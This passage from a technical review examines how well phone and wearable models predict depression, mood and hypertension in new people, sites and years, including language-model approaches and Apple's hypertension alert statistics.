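- *Mixup* creates artificial training examples by blending pairs of real ones, so that the model relies less on the details of any single example.
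- Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose link with depression is the same in every training domain.
- Domain-adversarial training pits two networks against each other. One tries to guess which domain the data came from, and the other learns features that make the guess harder.
- Common-specific decomposition keeps what the domains share in one set of model parameters and what is peculiar to each in another.
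- Meta-learning methods hold back some of the training domains during training, to rehearse the move to a new one.

The eight also included a neural network trained in the ordinary way, for comparison, and one that learns to place people with the same label close together.

Xu and colleagues added two methods of their own. The better one, Reorder, cuts four weeks of data into ten pieces and shuffles them. The network is trained to restore the original order and detect depression at the same time. The team hoped it would learn how routines carry over from day to day, which might be similar everywhere.

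The table gives the AUC for predicting weekly depression. Except in the Reorder column, each figure comes from whichever method did best on that test, which makes the older and general methods look slightly better than they are.

| Test | Best of nine older algorithms | Best of eight general methods | Reorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data set held out | 0.541 | 0.523 | 0.575 |
| The other university | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.524 |
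| The other year | 0.530 | 0.526 | 0.542 |
| The same students in the other year | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.616 |

The general methods barely beat chance on new students, and ordinary training did about as well as the specialised techniques. Many of these techniques come from image recognition, where they can rely on stable features such as the shape of a cat, which is much the same in a photograph and a drawing. Phone data may contain no equally stable pattern for depression.

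When one data set was held out for testing, Reorder's advantage was statistically significant but small, and its balanced accuracy was 55.2%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55.2%, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 1.23. In a group where 42% of students have symptoms, about the average here, a flag would raise a student's probability of having symptoms from 42% to 47%. Xu and colleagues consider the model unfit for real use.

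Testing a model on the university it wasn't trained on is the best check of how it performs in a new place, because no student attended both. When the team held out only one data set, the training data included the same university in the other year. In one data set, 58 of the 152 students had also taken part the year before, so unless the investigators removed them, the model had already been trained on data from some of the test students.

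The models did best on returning students, so Xu and colleagues conclude that differences between people reduce performance more than the passage of a year does. Another possible explanation is that someone with symptoms in 2018 was probably more likely than average to have them in 2019, so a model could score above chance by recognising the person's routine. The estimate is also uncertain because only 81 students returned.

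### Newer tests on held-out years

In 2026, *EmoPhone* repeated this kind of comparison with data from one Korean university. It covers 282 students who wore a Fitbit and carried their own Android phones for about four weeks in 2020, 2021 or 2022. They reported their mood about seven times a day, and the models had to tell whether ratings such as stress were high or low. The best models had these average AUCs:

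| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| The same student, later in the study | 0.598 |
| New students in the same year | 0.568 |
| A held-out year | 0.542 |

Results for stress fell the most, from 0.627 to 0.525. Adding domain generalisation to a network raised its AUC on a held-out year by at most 0.007, and the network still did not beat simpler models based on decision trees.

The order matches GLOBEM's, although the study predicted momentary mood rather than depression. The three tests are not fully comparable, because "high" meant above the student's own median in the first test and above the median of the whole training group in the other two. Between years, the investigators also cut the number of daily prompts from 15 to 10 and added keystroke data, so the lower score for a held-out year can't be attributed to time alone.

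Other recent work suggests that the problem is still unsolved. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, report that a language model predicted depression scores in held-out groups with errors 3% to 10% smaller than those of older methods. *OAK-Mind* (November 2026) describes generalisation as a challenge, citing GLOBEM and the study by Müller and colleagues as evidence.

### Mood in eight countries

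GLOBEM and *EmoPhone* each cover one country. Meegahapola and colleagues studied 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK in the autumn of 2020. The students submitted about 330,000 mood reports, and the models' task was to distinguish negative moods from neutral and positive ones.

Even within a country, the models mostly failed on new people, with an average AUC of 0.51. Mexico had the highest AUC, at 0.62, but only 20 students took part there, so each test used about four people, and the results varied widely between repeats. Models trained on seven countries and tested on the eighth had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.56.

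The much higher figures in the abstract, from 0.78 to 0.98, come from models whose training data included half of each test user's own reports. The team chose that half to balance users and moods, and doesn't mention splitting the reports by time. The average student supplied about 17 reports a day for four weeks, so a model could probably be trained on one report and tested on another from the same afternoon, which would inflate its score.

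These partly personal models still did worse when the rest of their training data came from a different country, with AUCs falling to between 0.66 and 0.73. Models transferred better between European countries. The Italian model had an AUC of 0.76 in Denmark and 0.78 in the UK, but no more than 0.70 elsewhere. Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that daily routines in these countries are more alike, though they warn that several of the groups were small. The pandemic may also have weakened all the models, since location data reveals little when most people stay at home.

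### When pooling two studies helps

If a model fails in new places because it was trained on data from only one, adding data from a second study might help. In *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this with the 48 students from StudentLife and a very different group, 61 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder who carried borrowed phones for up to a year in a study called CrossCheck. Both groups had answered questions about sleep quality and stress that were similar enough to compare.

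For each held-out person, the team trained one model on that person's own study and another on both studies. It repeated this with 432 combinations of model settings and counted how many did significantly better than always predicting the average answer in the training data.

| Prediction | People tested | Successful settings, own study | Successful settings, both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, patients | 51 | 24 | 67 |
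| Stress, patients | 51 | 28 | 86 |
| Sleep, students | 15 | 19 | 35 |
| Stress, students | 9 | 9 | 16 |

With 432 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 would succeed by chance. Models trained on one study therefore did no better than chance, and none of their successes survived a correction for multiple testing. Some successes of models trained on pooled data did survive the correction, mostly among the patients.

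Adler and colleagues compared the two approaches across all the settings and found that pooling reduced errors for sleep in both groups and for stress in the patients, but not for stress in the students. The last test included only nine students, so a real benefit would have been hard to detect. The two studies also worded the stress question differently, and students chose one of the two most stressed categories in 43% of their reports, compared with 23% for patients. Even where pooling helped, the best pooled model was about as accurate as the best model from a single study. But more settings worked with pooled data, so developers would have less need to find the right ones.

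The team then asked when pooling helps. For each held-out person, it trained a simple classifier to tell that person's sensor data from the training data. If the classifier's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the distance between the two is

$$d = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. When pooling reduced this distance, prediction errors also tended to fall, by 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for each unit of distance. For example, if pooling raised the classifier's error rate from 10% to 20%, the distance would fall from 1.6 to 1.2 and the prediction error would fall by about 0.03 points, which is a very small gain.

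When the team trained models only on the records most like the held-out person's, the distance between the training data and that person's data fell, but the predictions usually got worse, perhaps partly because the training sets were smaller. Adler and colleagues also point out that two people can behave alike and have different symptoms. More data can cover a wider range of routines, but it can't solve the problem of the same routine meaning different things in different groups.

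### Errors between groups

The same conflict can arise between groups within one study. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, used 16 weeks of phone data from 650 Android users across the United States. Their model was built to detect a score of 10 or more on the eight-item PHQ, and its overall AUC was only 0.55. They then looked at how it ranked people of different ages, sexes, races and incomes.

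An AUC calculated separately for each group can miss important errors. Suppose a model ranks every depressed person above every healthy person within each age group, but gives every young person a higher score than every old person. The AUC is 1.00 in each group but only 0.75 when equal-sized groups are combined, because every depressed older person ranks below every healthy younger one. A clinic that contacted people in order of their scores would call healthy young people before depressed old ones.

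Adler and colleagues therefore also compared each group's depressed members with healthy people from all other groups, and its healthy members with depressed people from all other groups. Among the 98 people with a family income below $20,000, the first comparison gave an AUC of 0.60 and the second 0.42. The model tended to give low-income people high scores whether or not they were depressed. Within that group, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Among the 110 people with incomes of $100,000 or more, the first comparison gave an AUC of 0.45, so the model tended to rank depressed members of this group below healthy people from the others.

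The pattern was similar for age. The AUC for distinguishing depressed people from healthy people in other age groups was 0.67 for depressed people aged 65 to 74, compared with 0.50 for those aged 18 to 25. The model also tended to give higher scores to women than to men, and to Black participants than to white ones. The study included 534 white participants, but only 61 Black participants and 22 people aged 65 to 74. The published intervals show how much the results changed when the team divided the same people differently, so they don't capture the full uncertainty of having so few people.

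Links between behaviour and depression differed between groups in ways that could produce these errors. Among people aged 18 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in morning phone use was associated with about 54% lower odds of depression. Among those aged 65 to 74, it was associated with about 80% higher odds, although that estimate was very uncertain. A regular daily pattern of movement was associated with less depression among employed people and more among people receiving disability benefits. Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for stressful reasons, such as dealing with a benefits office. Much of the study took place during the pandemic, when going out to work could also risk infection.

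Müller and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent disadvantage for minority groups, though rural users repeatedly had some of the lowest scores. The two findings are compatible because Müller and colleagues did not divide people by income, and they calculated the AUC within each group, which can't show whether a model scores a whole group too high.

Adler and colleagues recommend building models for specific populations, but the separate models that Müller and colleagues trained for demographic groups did little better than chance. Adding demographic information to the model raised the AUC in the large sample only from 0.57 to 0.60. Researchers may need to define groups by why people move or use their phones, but neither study recorded those reasons.

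### Skin tone and the optical pulse

The sensor itself can work less well for some people. Darker skin can give a weaker PPG signal because melanin absorbs some of the light. Melanin absorbs more green light, which most watches use, than infrared. A brighter light or better software may make up for the weaker signal.

Studies disagree on whether skin tone affects the accuracy of wearable heart rate measurements. *Accuracy in Wrist-Worn, Sensor-Based Measurements of Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure in a Diverse Cohort* (Shcherbina et al., 2017) tested seven devices on 60 people and found larger errors in those with darker skin. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent et al., 2020) tested six devices on 53 people and found no significant difference in accuracy across skin tones. *Accuracy of Heart Rate Measurement with Wrist-Worn Wearable Devices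 in Various Skin Tones* (Koerber et al., 2023) reviewed ten studies, of which four found lower accuracy in darker skin, four found no effect and two had mixed results.

Different devices and activities could explain some of the disagreement, and small samples could explain more. Researchers often sort skin into six types, so a study of 53 people averages about nine people per type and could easily miss a moderate difference between types.

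A watch can measure heart rate accurately and still be inaccurate at detecting atrial fibrillation, which depends on the timing of individual beats. If the watch discards weak signals, people with darker skin may get fewer readings, even if those readings are as accurate as everyone else's. A validation study should therefore report the errors and the share of discarded readings for each skin tone.

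### Holding out a site, then a year

Developers can check for all of these failures before release if they have data from several sites and years. They should finalize every part of the model before testing it, including how it fills gaps in the data, how it scales features and where it sets the threshold.

1. **Hold out a whole site.** Train on the other sites and test once on the one left out, then repeat for each site. Report every result, because an average can hide a large spread. The best of the nine older algorithms in GLOBEM had an AUC of 0.59 on one data set and about 0.52 on each of the other three.
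2. **Find out what went wrong.** If the AUC holds up but the probabilities are too high or too low, local data from a small group may be enough to recalibrate the model. Test the recalibrated model on different people from that site, and report the results from before and after. If the AUC itself falls towards 0.5, recalibration won't help.
3. **Hold out the latest year.** Train only on earlier years, and record any changes to the app, the devices or the questionnaires. Report returning participants separately from new ones, since GLOBEM's results for the two differed so much.
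4. **Report each group.** Give the number of people and the number of cases, with a confidence interval. Compare cases in each group with non-cases in the others, and the reverse, as well as giving the AUC within the group.

*PULSE* (2026) similarly recommends separating results for new populations, new people in a known population, and personalised models, instead of looking for a single accuracy figure.

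In this invented example, a model faces 400 people at a new site, 80 of whom have the condition:

| Age | People | Cases | Cases flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 250 | 50 | 40 | 80% (67% to 89%) |
| 30 to 64 | 120 | 24 | 17 | 71% (51% to 85%) |
| 65 and over | 30 | 6 | 3 | 50% (19% to 81%) |

The overall sensitivity of 75% mostly reflects the youngest group. The test included only 30 people aged 65 and over, so the model may miss half of the cases in that group, or it may work as well for them as for anyone else. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten points in that group, the developers would need around 62 cases. At this site's rate of one case in five, they would have to test about 310 people.

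## General, personal and pre-trained models

A new user who spends 20 hours a day at home may be depressed or may have lived that way for years. A model with no earlier data from this user can't distinguish these cases, which helps explain the poor results on new people. Developers can train one general model for everyone, train a separate model for each person, or start with a general model and adjust it to each person.

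| Model | Labelled data it needs | What a new user gets | Fair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Many labelled people, but nothing from the new user | A prediction after the first days of sensor data | People held out entirely |
| Personal | Weeks or months of ratings from that one person | Nothing until then | The person's later days, compared with their own average |
| General, then adjusted | Many labelled people and some ratings from the new user | A general prediction at first, then a more personal one | Held-out people, with their early weeks for adjustment and their later weeks for scoring |

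Personal models require the most effort from the user. The ones Schreynemackers and colleagues built needed at least 60 days of evening ratings before they could predict anything.

Developers can adapt a general model to one person by training it further on that person's data (fine-tuning) or by giving it their earlier questionnaire answers as input. They can also express each feature relative to the person's usual range, which requires a few weeks of sensor data but no ratings.

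### What one questionnaire answer is worth

A single answer from a new user can greatly improve predictions, even without sensor data. In the study discussed earlier, depression scores have a variance of 25, of which 20 comes from lasting differences between people and 5 from changes within each person over time. For a new user who hasn't answered any questions, the best guess is the population average, which has an average squared error of 25.

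After $n$ answers, the best guess is a weighted average of the user's own mean and the population's. The weight on the user's own mean is

$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}/\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

With these variances, one answer gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the population average is 6 and the new user scores 12, the best guess for the next score is 10.8.

| Answers from the user | Weight on the user's own mean | Average squared error | $R^2$ |
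|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 9.0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.98 | 5.4 | 0.79 |

A model that receives one earlier answer from each test user therefore has to exceed an $R^2$ of 0.64 to show that its sensor data improve the predictions. This calculation assumes that the ups and downs are independent, but real moods carry over from week to week, so a recent answer would usually predict the next one even better.

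### Two results from the College Experience Study

The College Experience Study followed 215 Dartmouth students between 2017 and 2022. Their phones recorded behaviour, and each week they answered the PHQ-4, which has two questions about depression and two about anxiety. Two teams reached opposite conclusions about personalisation when they used these data to forecast whether a student's score would be normal (0–3), mild (4–6), moderate (7–9) or severe (10–12).

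In *From Detection to Forecasting*, Gala, Sprigler and colleagues found that general models did best. They kept the 121 students with at least 160 records. In each round, they trained the models on 89 students and tested them on the other 32. The best general model was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

| Training data | Accuracy |
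|---|---|
| All training students, XGBoost | 77.7% |
| All training students, linear regression | 77.2% |
| The same linear model, fine-tuned on the test student | 73.2% |
| Only the test student's own history, after 15 weeks | 74.4% |
| The most similar training student, linear regression | 59.1% |

The drop in score after fine-tuning is limited evidence against personalisation, because the team also had to switch to a different fitting method to update the linear models after every new answer. That switch may itself have lowered the score.

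The general models also received each test student's four previous observations, each containing a PHQ-4 result and five scores for sleep, social time and other activities. About 63% of all reports were normal, so a model could do well by predicting that most students would stay as they were. For models trained on one student's history, accuracy correlated at about −0.89 with how much that student's scores varied. These models worked for students whose scores hardly changed but failed for the students a warning system would need to follow. XGBoost identified only 32% of severe reports.

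Another experiment by Gala and colleagues suggests how much the earlier answers contributed. They first forecast the next week's activity scores, then used a second model to convert these into a PHQ-4 category. The second model did not use earlier answers, and the accuracy of the general models fell from 75–78% to 67–69%. The team attributes the fall to a mismatch between the aims of the two steps, but losing the student's past answers could also explain it. Even 69% may overstate accuracy for new people, because the second model came from earlier work on the same data set and may have been trained on data from some of the test students.

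Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, found that personalisation helped greatly. They first gave their models behavioural features but no earlier PHQ-4 scores, then personalised them by adding a number identifying the student. They scored the models with macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so the rare severe category counts as much as the normal one.

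| Model | Macro-F1 without identity | Macro-F1 with identity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, a network that weighs different days against each other | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Multi-layer perceptron, a simpler network | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Labelling every student normal would score 0.18, so the simpler network had learned nothing useful without the students' identities. It correctly identified none of the severe cases.

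Feng and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of each student's records and tested on the last 20%, so every test student was also in the training data, and a model could use each student's identifying number to learn their usual category. That is acceptable for a product that follows known patients, but a new user has no such number. The team also doesn't report the score for repeating each student's most common past category, so the sensor data may have added little to that score.

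The forecast was also partly detection. The models used a week of sensor data to predict the PHQ-4 category at the end of the following week, but the PHQ-4 asks about the past two weeks, so the sensor data already covered half of the period that students were describing.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the best models had access to the student's own past answers, as an input in one study and through the student's identifying number in the other. Neither study shows how well phone data alone would work for a new student.

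Other work also favours personal models. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Kathan and colleagues in which personalised models predicted depression severity better than global ones. Meegahapola and colleagues' partly personal mood models did much better than their general ones, though the way the researchers split the data probably inflated the gain. But Schreynemackers and colleagues' personal models predicted only slightly better than each person's own average did.

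### Pre-training on unlabelled records

Labelled data are scarce because someone has to answer a questionnaire or see a clinician, while watches produce unlabelled data all day. Pre-training, as in LSM-2, uses the unlabelled data to train a model that converts a recording into a set of numbers, called a representation. The small model that predicts a condition from the representation has far fewer weights to learn than a full model, so it needs labelled data from fewer people.

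LSM-2 learned by reconstructing hidden parts of a day's data. Another common method, contrastive learning, often trains a model to give similar representations to two stretches of data from the same person and different representations to stretches from different people. The model learns what is stable about a person, which suits detecting lasting conditions. But it also learns to recognise people, so evaluating it with a record-wise split would be especially misleading.

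Apple's Wearable Behavior Model is one of the largest examples. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) pre-trained it on more than 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 people, or roughly 21 months per person. It uses behavioural measures that the devices have already calculated, instead of raw pulse or movement signals. The team tested it on 57 health-related tasks, covering both lasting traits and states that change over time. It did especially well on tasks closely tied to behaviour, such as predicting sleep. Combining it with representations of raw sensor data improved the results, which suggests that the two kinds of data contain partly different information.

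A model's success at predicting sleep is weak evidence that it can predict depression, because a watch's measurements are much more closely related to sleep than to mood. A count of 57 tasks can obscure this difference. Readers can judge a model better by comparing its result for the condition in question with that of a simple model that uses age, sex and a few features.

Pre-training only partly solves the new-user problem. The small model trained in the final step is still a general model, and it can still fail to distinguish someone who usually stays home from someone who has become withdrawn. To test how well it works for new users, investigators should exclude the test participants' data from both pre-training and the final step.

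### Language models on sensor data

A large language model is also pre-trained, but mostly on text. It may have read that depression disturbs sleep and reduces activity, so in principle it could interpret a phone record without any labelled examples. Four recent studies have tried this, and they differed in how much the system knew about the people it was tested on:

| Study | Language models | Test data | The test person's own answers |
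|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3 (three sizes), GPT-4.1 | The last fifth of each student's records | Labelled examples in the best versions |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, also GPT-5.0 and others | Students in a held-out data set | None |
| *PULSE* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 held-out cancer survivors | All earlier answers |
| *OAK-Mind* | GPT-5.4, also four others | 164 students, one comparison each | One earlier questionnaire |

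Stronger language models are now available and may do better.

The simplest approach is to put the numbers into the prompt. Feng and colleagues gave each feature a readable name and unit, arranged the days in a table and asked for a PHQ-4 category. Without examples, each model put most or all students in a single category. The smallest and largest versions of Qwen3 classified every case as normal, the middle one classified most as moderate, and GPT-4.1 classified nearly all as mild. Because the models received the same data, these differences reflected each model's initial bias more than the students' behaviour.

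Adding recent or similar records with their correct labels raised macro-F1 to about 0.44, still well below the Transformer's 0.58. The four language models' best scores were within 0.001 of each other, even though the models differ greatly in size. That could happen if each model mostly repeated the category in its examples, but the team didn't test this.

The team also fine-tuned Qwen3 with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning scored 0.38 at best, which was worse than putting examples in the prompt. The language models did best when the table contained weekly averages of five broad behaviours instead of daily values for 35 features.

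### TimeSRL and a held-out data set

Fan and colleagues made the summary part of what the model learns. In their system, TimeSRL, Qwen3-4B first reads 14 days of data and describes them in words, for example that sleep was mostly stable apart from one very short night. It then predicts an anxiety or depression score from 0 to 6 using only that description. The team hoped that descriptions would carry over to new groups better than numbers do.

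Nobody had written model descriptions to learn from, so the team used reinforcement learning. For each training example, the model produces eight descriptions and a prediction from each. A prediction $p$ of a true score $y$ earns the reward

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p-y)^2}{2 \times 1.2^2}\right)$$

An exact answer scores 1, an answer one point off scores 0.71, and an answer two points off scores 0.25. Training then raises the probability of attempts that score above the average of the eight. A description counts as good if it leads to an accurate prediction.

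The team trained on two of three GLOBEM data sets and tested on the third, repeating this for each. These are the average errors in points:

| Method | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSRL | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Best older method | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Linear regression | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.0, prompt only | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 2.22 | 2.88 |

Most of the improvement over plain Qwen3-4B came from reinforcement learning. A model trained to predict directly, without writing a description, had an error of 1.34 for both scores. Without the training, asking for a description produced worse predictions than asking for the score directly. In one example, the untrained models focused on one bad night and predicted severe anxiety for a student who scored 1.

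TimeSRL beat the best older method by only 0.04 points on a seven-level scale. The team reports this difference as statistically significant, but the test treated repeated answers from the same student as independent. On the College Experience data, TimeSRL led by 0.01 points for anxiety and tied for depression.

A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with guessing the same score for every student. Most students have low scores, so such a guess can do well. Suppose that out of 100 students, 30 score 0, 25 score 1, 20 score 2, 10 score 3, 8 score 4, 4 score 5 and 3 score 6. Guessing 1 for everyone would give an average error of 1.25 without any sensor data. The real scores may be spread differently, but without this comparison, an error of 1.22 doesn't show that the system can tell depressed students from others.

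Fan and colleagues also trained TimeSRL on the College Experience data and tested it on GLOBEM, which used different devices and features. Its average error was 1.29 points for anxiety and 1.43 for depression. Reorder, the method developed for GLOBEM, had errors of 1.54 and 3.19 in the same test. The comparison overstates TimeSRL's advantage, because Reorder could use only the features that the team had matched by hand across the two studies. Reorder's average error of 3.19 for depression also suggests that it failed in this test, since answering "3" every time could never be wrong by more than 3 points.

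The transfer is still useful evidence. A language model can use a new list of features without anyone first matching them to the old ones, and for anxiety the transferred TimeSRL did only 0.05 points worse than when it was trained on GLOBEM itself. For depression, however, it did worse than linear regression trained on other GLOBEM data.

### Agents that query the record

A fixed summary may leave out the comparison that matters for a particular person. *PULSE* instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight tools for searching the data. The model could retrieve one sensor's readings over a chosen period, compare today's readings with the person's usual level, or look up similar days. Ordinary software did the arithmetic. The model typically made 6 to 12 requests before answering.

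The data came from cancer survivors who answered three surveys a day for five weeks. The system had to predict whether a person wanted to change how they were feeling and whether they were available for a short exercise or other support. The investigators tested it on 4,112 survey entries from 50 people. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| System | Wants to change feelings | Available |
|---|---|---|
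| Random forest, sensors only | 0.501 | 0.496 |
| Claude with a fixed summary, no current diary | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| Claude with tools, no current diary | 0.651 | 0.713 |
| Claude with tools and current diary | 0.743 | 0.722 |

The rise from about 0.50 to 0.713 may not be due to the passive data, because the agent's tools did more than search sensor records. Even without the current diary entry, the agent could look up the person's earlier answers to the same two questions and their outcomes on similar days. The random forest had access to neither. A version with the answer history but no sensor data would show which of the two mattered, but the study did not include one.

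The scores for individual people also suggest that the history mattered. With the diary, balanced accuracy for availability was 0.722 across all entries pooled together, but averaged only 0.603 when calculated separately for each person. Such a gap could arise if, in an extreme case, one person were available at 90 of 100 prompts and another at 10 of 100. A system that always predicted each person's usual answer would have a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 90%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Within each person it would score 0.50, because it couldn't tell when that person was available and when they weren't. The within-person score is the relevant one for a product that decides when to send a message.

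The gap was smaller for the wish to change feelings (0.743 pooled and 0.698 per person), so the full system did detect some changes from one moment to the next, although it also used the current diary.

Predictions were only slightly less accurate for new users. Averaged over these two predictions and two others about mood, balanced accuracy was 0.029 lower for a person's first ten entries than for those after the fortieth. The agent had other information from the start, including labelled cases from similar people and a profile with psychological trait measures.

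The test covered only moments when people had completed the survey. *PULSE* is meant to help when they haven't, and people who skip a survey may be in a different state. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Each prediction took 30 to 90 seconds and about 88,000 tokens of input (the word fragments that language models process), so the researchers tested only 50 of the 399 people with enough data.

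### Judging change from one baseline

*OAK-Mind* needs no labelled examples from other people. A new user answers one questionnaire, and at least 50 days later the system judges whether their symptoms have improved, stayed the same or worsened. Four copies of GPT-5.4 each compare one type of data (sleep, activity, mobility or phone use) across two 14-day periods. Their instructions include findings from published research. A fifth copy combines the four reports, and a sixth estimates how the person would now answer the questionnaire.

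The researchers tested it on 124 students from GLOBEM and 40 from the College Experience Study. Random guessing among the three possible outcomes would give a balanced accuracy of 0.33.

| Prediction | *OAK-Mind* | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, GLOBEM | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Depression, College Experience | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety, GLOBEM | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Anxiety, College Experience | 0.47 | 0.46 |

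The depression result on GLOBEM is the most promising. The system classified 56% of students correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 65%, while the best conventional model reached 47%. In the College Experience data, plain accuracy was 52% against 48%, a difference of fewer than two of the 40 students. The conventional models were trained on only 290 pairs for GLOBEM and 93 for the College Experience Study. This is a fair comparison for a small clinic with few labels, but with larger training sets the conventional models might do better than the system.

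Both kinds of model received the student's first score, which is informative by itself because, for example, someone who starts at 0 can't improve. The researchers compared the system with always predicting "stable" but not with a rule based on the first score. They also counted any change of one point as real, although a student could gain or lose a point by answering one question slightly differently.

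### Whether the language model had seen the data before

Excluding test participants from fine-tuning is not enough if the language model was already trained on their data. GLOBEM and the College Experience Study are public data sets, and companies train language models on large collections of online material that outsiders can't inspect. Neither Fan and colleagues nor *OAK-Mind* discusses in the main text whether that material included these data sets.

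Simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. If Qwen3-4B had memorised the GLOBEM scores, it should have predicted them accurately even before tuning, but its average error for depression was 2.88 points. Similarly, *OAK-Mind* gave GPT-5.4 the same GLOBEM data in a single plain prompt, and the model scored no better than predicting that everyone was stable.

Information about the test students could also reach a language model less obviously, through published findings. Researchers have written many papers about these students, and the model's training data may include a finding that a certain habit went with depression in this group. The research findings in *OAK-Mind*'s instructions could also include some from the same data sets. In either case, a rule drawn from the test students would look like general medical knowledge.

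*PULSE* is less exposed to this problem because it used data obtained from the original study team and kept the 50 test people out of the labelled cases that the agent could search. Developers who want to rule the problem out can test on records collected after the language model's training ended. They should also record the exact model version, since a newer version may have been trained on more recent data.

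## Turning a score into an alert

A finished product alerts the user only when the model's score reaches a threshold set by the developers. A lower threshold catches more people who have the condition but also alerts more people who don't. Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, so it can't reduce both missed cases and false alerts.

Apple's hypertension notification, which the US regulator cleared in September 2025, is a well-documented example. Apple (2025) chose a threshold that favours high specificity. In the main study of its validation paper, the watch alerted 41.2% of people with hypertension and 7.7% of people without it. The table applies these rates to 1,000 adults, 300 of whom have undiagnosed hypertension. The other two rows are illustrative and assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without hypertension.

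| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 64% | 80% | 192 | 108 | 140 | 58% |
| Apple's | 41.2% | 92.3% | 124 | 176 | 54 | 70% |
| Higher | 20% | 98% | 59 | 241 | 14 | 81% |

The lower threshold would find 68 more cases than Apple's and cause 86 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case.

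### From 30 days of pulse readings to one decision

About every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of PPG if its accelerometer shows that the wearer is sitting still. A neural network converts each recording into features. Apple pre-trained this network without blood pressure readings, on unlabelled data from more than 86,000 people. Linear models that Apple trained on home cuff readings from more than 9,800 people then give each recording a risk score. The software discards scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and compares the average with the threshold, without ever showing the user a blood pressure value.

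Averaging can't remove an error that lasts all month, such as one caused by a feature of the wearer's pulse that resembles hypertension.

Apple tested the notification on adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with an arm cuff every morning and night. Of the 2,229 people who enrolled, 1,863 supplied enough data, meaning at least 15 usable days, according to a summary published by the US regulator (FDA, 2025). Apple counted people as hypertensive if their cuff readings averaged at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic.

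| Average home blood pressure (mm Hg) | People | Alerted | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated: 120–129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1: 130–134 or 80–84 | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2: 135 or more, or 85 or more | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension (bottom two rows), a sensitivity of 41.2%. It gave no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension (top two rows), a specificity of 92.3%.

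The share of people alerted rises gradually with blood pressure, without jumping at the cut-off for hypertension. As a result, 53 of the 99 false alarms went to people with elevated blood pressure. Apple argues that these alerts are still useful, because such people may benefit from seeing a doctor and changing their habits. But the watch missed 46% of people with stage 2 hypertension, who have the most to gain from treatment.

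*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026), a widely read summary for family doctors, reports that the watch identified 214 of 585 people, with a sensitivity of 41.2%. But 214 of 585 is 36.6%. The percentage and the denominator match Apple's paper, so Lin probably swapped two digits of Apple's count, 241. The denominator is 585, rather than 1,863 or 2,229, because sensitivity is calculated only among people who have hypertension.

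Japan's regulator counted slightly differently. PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 41.3% (243 of 589), counting as missed 15 people with hypertension whose watches recorded too little data. It leaves out of the specificity 68 people without hypertension whose watches also recorded too little data. Neither choice matters much here, since dropping the 15 would raise sensitivity only to 42.3%. The summary also gives the study's preset goals, a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%, which a watch could have met while missing almost seven in ten cases.

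### What an alert means for a particular person

How likely hypertension is after an alert also depends on how likely it was before. Apple's likelihood ratios connect the two:

$$LR^{+} = \frac{0.412}{1 - 0.923} = 5.35 \qquad LR^{-} = \frac{1 - 0.412}{0.923} = 0.64$$

An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35, and a month without one multiplies them by 0.64. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) calls the first moderate evidence for hypertension and the second weak evidence against it.

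The ratios apply to odds, so a probability $p$ has to become odds first and the result has to become a probability again:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad p = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}}$$

Among American adults aged 60 or over who aren't aware of having hypertension, about 45% have it. Their odds of having it are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. An alert raises the odds to 0.82 × 5.35, or 4.4, which is a probability of 81%. Without an alert, the odds fall to 0.82 × 0.64, or 0.52, which is still a probability of 34%.

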